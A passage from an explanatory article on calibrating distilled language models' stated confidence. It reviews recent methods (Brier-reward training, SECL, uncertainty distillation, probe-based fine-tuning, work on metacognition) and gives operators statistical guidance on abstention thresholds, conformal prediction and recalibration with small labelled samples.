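| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward plus a second model that predicts correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward halved the pretrained model's out-of-domain calibration error, while the ordinary reward increased it. But the resulting ECE of 0.21 is still seven times the in-domain figure, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that out-of-domain calibration error often remains high. The method also requires a full run of reinforcement learning and a correct answer for every training question.

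In one variant, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using 500 of its own solutions with analyses of their uncertainty written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Out-of-domain calibration was better with this step than without it (an ECE of 0.18 compared with 0.25), but accuracy was lower (43.8% compared with 50.9%). They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

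### Training during use, without labels

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, avoid the need for labels by continuing to train the model on the questions it receives. Their method, SECL, assumes that a model judges a finished answer better than it states its confidence in it. The model first answers a question. The prompt then asks whether that answer is correct, and SECL records the probability of the token "True". It does the same for several alternative answers, because models tend to affirm whatever answer the prompt contains. If *P*ₐ is the probability of "True" for the model's answer and *P*ₖ the probability for alternative *k*, the score is

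$$s=\frac{\exp(P_a/\tau)}{\exp(P_a/\tau)+\sum_k \exp(P_k/\tau)},$$

where τ is a fixed temperature.

When the score and the stated confidence are more than one bin apart on a ten-bin scale, SECL makes a small update to move the confidence towards the score. The target for each question is at most 0.075 from the stated confidence, so a stated confidence of 0.95 with a score of 0.30 gets a target of 0.875. To save compute, SECL makes these updates in bursts of 50 questions, which start when the spread of the model's output probabilities changes.

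Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on 2,000 questions, starting with school mathematics, then moving to MMLU, ARC-Challenge and finally TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They then reversed the order.

| Model | ECE untreated | ECE after SECL | ECE after SECL, reversed order | AUROC untreated | AUROC after SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.510 | 0.587 |
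| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.684 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.558 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.600 | 0.521 |

ECE fell by 56% to 78% in the first order but by 16% to 60% in the reverse order, and an operator can't choose the order in which users bring new tasks. AUROC fell for three of the four models. Phi's ended close to chance, so its confidence was almost no help in finding its errors, even though it had become more accurate on average.

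The combined ECE also obscures differences between tasks. Gemma's ECE was 0.056 over the whole sequence but 0.210 on TruthfulQA, down from 0.267. The scoring formula may contribute to these differences. At the temperature used for Llama 3.2 3B, the printed formula can't give a score above 0.58 when there are four options, even if the model is certain of its answer and rejects the other three. That ceiling suits questions on which about half the answers are right, but it could make the model underconfident on an easy task.

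SECL works only if the model's judgements are better calibrated than its stated confidence. For Qwen 2.5 3B they were not, and SECL did not help. Agreement among ten samples was a worse target than the score. When Hedna and colleagues used it, Llama 3.2 3B's ECE rose from 0.170 without treatment to 0.432.

### Teaching a model to state a better estimate

Agreement among samples can be a better target if it is first corrected using labels. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 labelled questions and measured how often answers were right at each level of agreement. If answers that appear in 90 of 100 samples are right 70% of the time, the method assigns them a confidence of 70%. Hager and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to add one of five phrases to its answer, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".

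Training requires two million sampled answers, but afterwards the model needs only one answer per question. On MMLU, AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B was 0.743, compared with 0.548 from prompting the model for its confidence. Accuracy was lower, at 53.2% compared with 61.3%. The test questions came from the same collection as the labelled ones, so these figures don't show whether "high confidence" has the same meaning on a new task.

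Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested transfer directly. They trained a probe on 10,000 labelled TriviaQA questions to predict, from a model's hidden state just before it answers, whether the answer will be right. They then had the model answer training questions 20 times each, replaced the confidence written in each answer with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned the pretrained version of the model on 10,000 of the edited answers. Users of the fine-tuned model don't need access to its hidden states.

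Their main test used Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba had distilled from larger models. The out-of-domain column averages results on three other collections of short factual questions.

| Source of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Original model, rescaled with TriviaQA labels | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Trained on the share of its answers that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 |
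| Trained on the probe's estimate for each answer | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Trained on the probe's average for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

The second row is a much harder test of rescaling than ARC-Challenge, because the original model's accuracy fell from 73% on TriviaQA to 26% on the other collections. Xi and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence value with the accuracy observed at nearby confidence values and never reverses the order of two values. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 80% of the time on TriviaQA, the rescaled model will report 80% for such answers on every task, even one where only 35% of them are right.

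The third row is relevant to the repair by Zhang and colleagues, which also used the model's success rate as its target but measured it from new attempts during training. Success rates were more accurate labels than the probe's estimates, but training on them produced a less calibrated model. Xi and colleagues think the probe's estimates are easier to learn because they come from information already in the model's hidden states. Success rates also vary for other reasons, and the model can only memorise that variation question by question.

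Training on the probe's estimates gave the largest out-of-domain improvement in this comparison, but the tasks were all similar in form. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. Qwen3-14B also remained overconfident about errors it made consistently. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, Xi and colleagues asked each question with the options in four orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, its average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89, depending on how they measured it. The probe's own average was 0.67.

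### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer an explanation for these undetected errors in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics were absent from the training set.

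For each question, they compared two quantities. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M},$$

where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities *p* over the *M* options. Equal probabilities give a consistency of 0, and certainty gives 1. If a model puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy on that question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

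Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on test topics (0.04 on average). After training, a probe's readout of their confidence had a correlation of 0.73. However, when Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on some medical topics and tested it on others, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was lower where the model's answers varied and high where it was reliably right, but it was also high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Confidence never fell below 25%, the chance level, although accuracy on many questions was far lower.

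On arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test topic was very similar to the training topics, whereas ophthalmology, for example, differs a lot from other branches of medicine. To check whether similarity was the cause, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every data set. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence still followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but followed consistency more closely on science and medicine. When models were trained on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency more closely on every data set.

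The same pattern held for individual questions. The farther a test question was in meaning from its 100 nearest training questions, the closer the model's confidence was to its consistency and the farther from its accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance predicts this only roughly. Confidence also began to track consistency earlier in training than it did accuracy. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can estimate its consistency on any question but has to learn to estimate its accuracy from examples on each topic.

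The correlation of 0.81 is substantial, which suggests that the models learned something about accuracy on distant questions. Consistency is useful there because a competent model's consistent answers are usually right. On a task where the model is less competent, consistency may stay high but be a weaker sign of accuracy.

This kind of confidence can therefore reveal some errors in a student trained on a larger model's answers, depending on their cause. Low consistency can show that the student is guessing at an unknown chemist's birthplace, but if it has learned a wrong answer from its teacher, it can repeat that answer as consistently as a correct one. Yax and colleagues did not compare distilled models with others, so how often each case arises in students is unknown.

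Suppose a student model answers 100 questions on an unfamiliar task. It answers 80 of them consistently, getting 60 right and 20 wrong. It answers the other 20 inconsistently, getting 5 right and 15 wrong. Sending the inconsistent answers to a person removes 15 of the 35 errors. A quarter of the remaining answers are wrong, and a stricter consistency threshold won't help if the wrong answers are as consistent as the right ones. Wang found a similar remainder of errors among unanimous answers about company filings.

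### Abstention thresholds and conformal prediction

An operator who can't recalibrate a model may still be able to bound its error rate by setting an abstention threshold, a confidence level below which the system doesn't answer. Suppose the operator fixes a threshold, checks 100 randomly chosen answers above it and finds 4 errors. A binomial calculation then gives an upper limit of about 9% for the true error rate, at 95% confidence. If the operator tried many thresholds on the same answers and kept the best, this limit would be too low, and the operator would need to check it on a fresh sample.

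Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. For a multiple-choice task with a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Take 99 labelled questions and record the probability the student gave to the correct option in each.
2. Find the tenth-lowest of these probabilities and use it as the cutoff.
3. For each new question, return every option whose probability is at least the cutoff.

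If the new question comes from the same source as the 99, the probability of its correct option is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. At most 10 of those ranks fall below the cutoff, so the set contains the correct option at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the student's probabilities are miscalibrated.

Poor probabilities make the sets larger. If a student gives the correct option a probability of 0.01 on 15 of the 99 questions, the cutoff can't be higher than 0.01. The returned sets will then include nearly every option, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't help anyone who needs an answer.

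Both methods assume that labelled and new questions come from the same source. Suppose the cutoff is 0.2 because 10% of correct options score below it on familiar tasks. If 30% score below it on an unfamiliar task, the sets will contain the right answer only 70% of the time. The stated rate will still be 90%, and the system's output won't show the drop. Weighted versions can correct for a known change in the mix of questions, but they need labelled examples that resemble the new ones.

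Even if the mix of questions stays the same, the guarantee is only an average over all of them. A system can reach 90% overall with 92% on familiar questions, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 72% on the rest.

Abstaining from whole answers also hurts performance when an answer contains many claims. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, scored long answers on both the number and the share of claims that outside evidence supported. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 untreated and 30.2 after training to abstain. Luo and colleagues instead trained it to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps. This raised the score to 69.1, and on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher raised it to 70.6. The five test sets differed from the training prompts, so the benefit transferred, but the score doesn't measure whether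 the reliability marks were calibrated.

### Using 50 to 200 labelled local examples

An operator can seldom learn from published results how well calibrated a model is on local work. Hedna and colleagues cite a review of 519 health-care studies of language models, of which 95.4% measured accuracy and 1.2% measured calibration. The fine-tuning repairs above used 3,000 to 20,000 labelled questions, but an operator with 50 to 200 labelled examples can still detect a large gap between confidence and accuracy and correct the average error in confidence.

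The examples should be a random sample of real queries from the new task, including ones the model answers confidently. The first thing to calculate is the overconfidence gap. At an accuracy near 70%, its standard error is about 6.5 percentage points with 50 examples and about 3 points with 200. Fifty examples are therefore enough to detect a 20-point gap, but a 5-point gap may be due to chance even with 200.

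ECE is misleading with so few examples, because random variation within each bin counts as error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives confidences close to 0.7. With 50 answers in ten equal bins, its measured ECE would be about 0.17 on average, and with 200 answers it would still be about 0.08. Using two or three wide bins together with the Brier score is safer.

With about 50 examples, it is best to fit a single number. For token probabilities this can be the temperature. Another choice, which also works for stated percentages that vary, is to shift every confidence *c* by the same amount *b* on the log-odds scale:

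$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'}=\log\frac{c}{1-c}+b.$$

The operator chooses *b* so that the mean corrected confidence *c*′ equals local accuracy. If the model states 0.90 on nearly everything and is right 68% of the time, *b* is about −1.44. A stated 0.90 then becomes 0.68, and an occasional 0.97 becomes 0.88. With closer to 200 examples, the operator can also fit a multiplier for the original log-odds (Platt scaling). Isotonic regression is more flexible and can easily fit chance patterns in a sample this small.

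To check the correction, the operator can divide the examples into five parts, fit it on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. If the Brier score doesn't improve on the test parts, the operator can instead report the local accuracy for every answer. That figure is roughly calibrated but can't help anyone choose which answers to check. The same applies if the model states 95% regardless of the question, as many of the small models in Cacioli's trivia test nearly did.

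None of these corrections changes how the model's answers rank by confidence, so confident errors stay at the top. Someone should read the wrong answers among the most confident ones. To claim with 95% statistical confidence that fewer than 5% of answers above a threshold are wrong, the operator would need to check 59 of them and find no errors. If errors are common even at the highest confidence, a threshold won't solve the problem, and the system needs evidence from outside the model, such as a source document, a person, or a second model trained on different data. A second model fine-tuned on the same larger model's outputs may repeat the same mistakes.

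Before using SECL, a label-free repair, an operator can also use local labelled examples to check whether it is worth trying, by comparing how well calibrated the model's True/False judgements and stated confidence are. If the judgements are no better calibrated, as with Qwen 2.5 3B, the model has nothing useful to learn from SECL.

Conformal prediction with a 90% target can run on 50 examples, but the coverage from any one sample typically varies by about 4 points around the target. With 200 examples, it varies by about 2 points. Splitting 200 examples among four tasks leaves 50 for each, so an operator may have to choose between a precise average across the tasks and a rough figure for each one.

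Any correction applies to the task its labelled examples came from. An operator can flag new queries that differ greatly in meaning from those examples, using the same kind of distance measure as Yax and colleagues. This identifies queries on which the model's confidence is untested, but not which answers are wrong. When many such queries arrive, the operator should send them to a person until someone has labelled a sample and refitted the correction.
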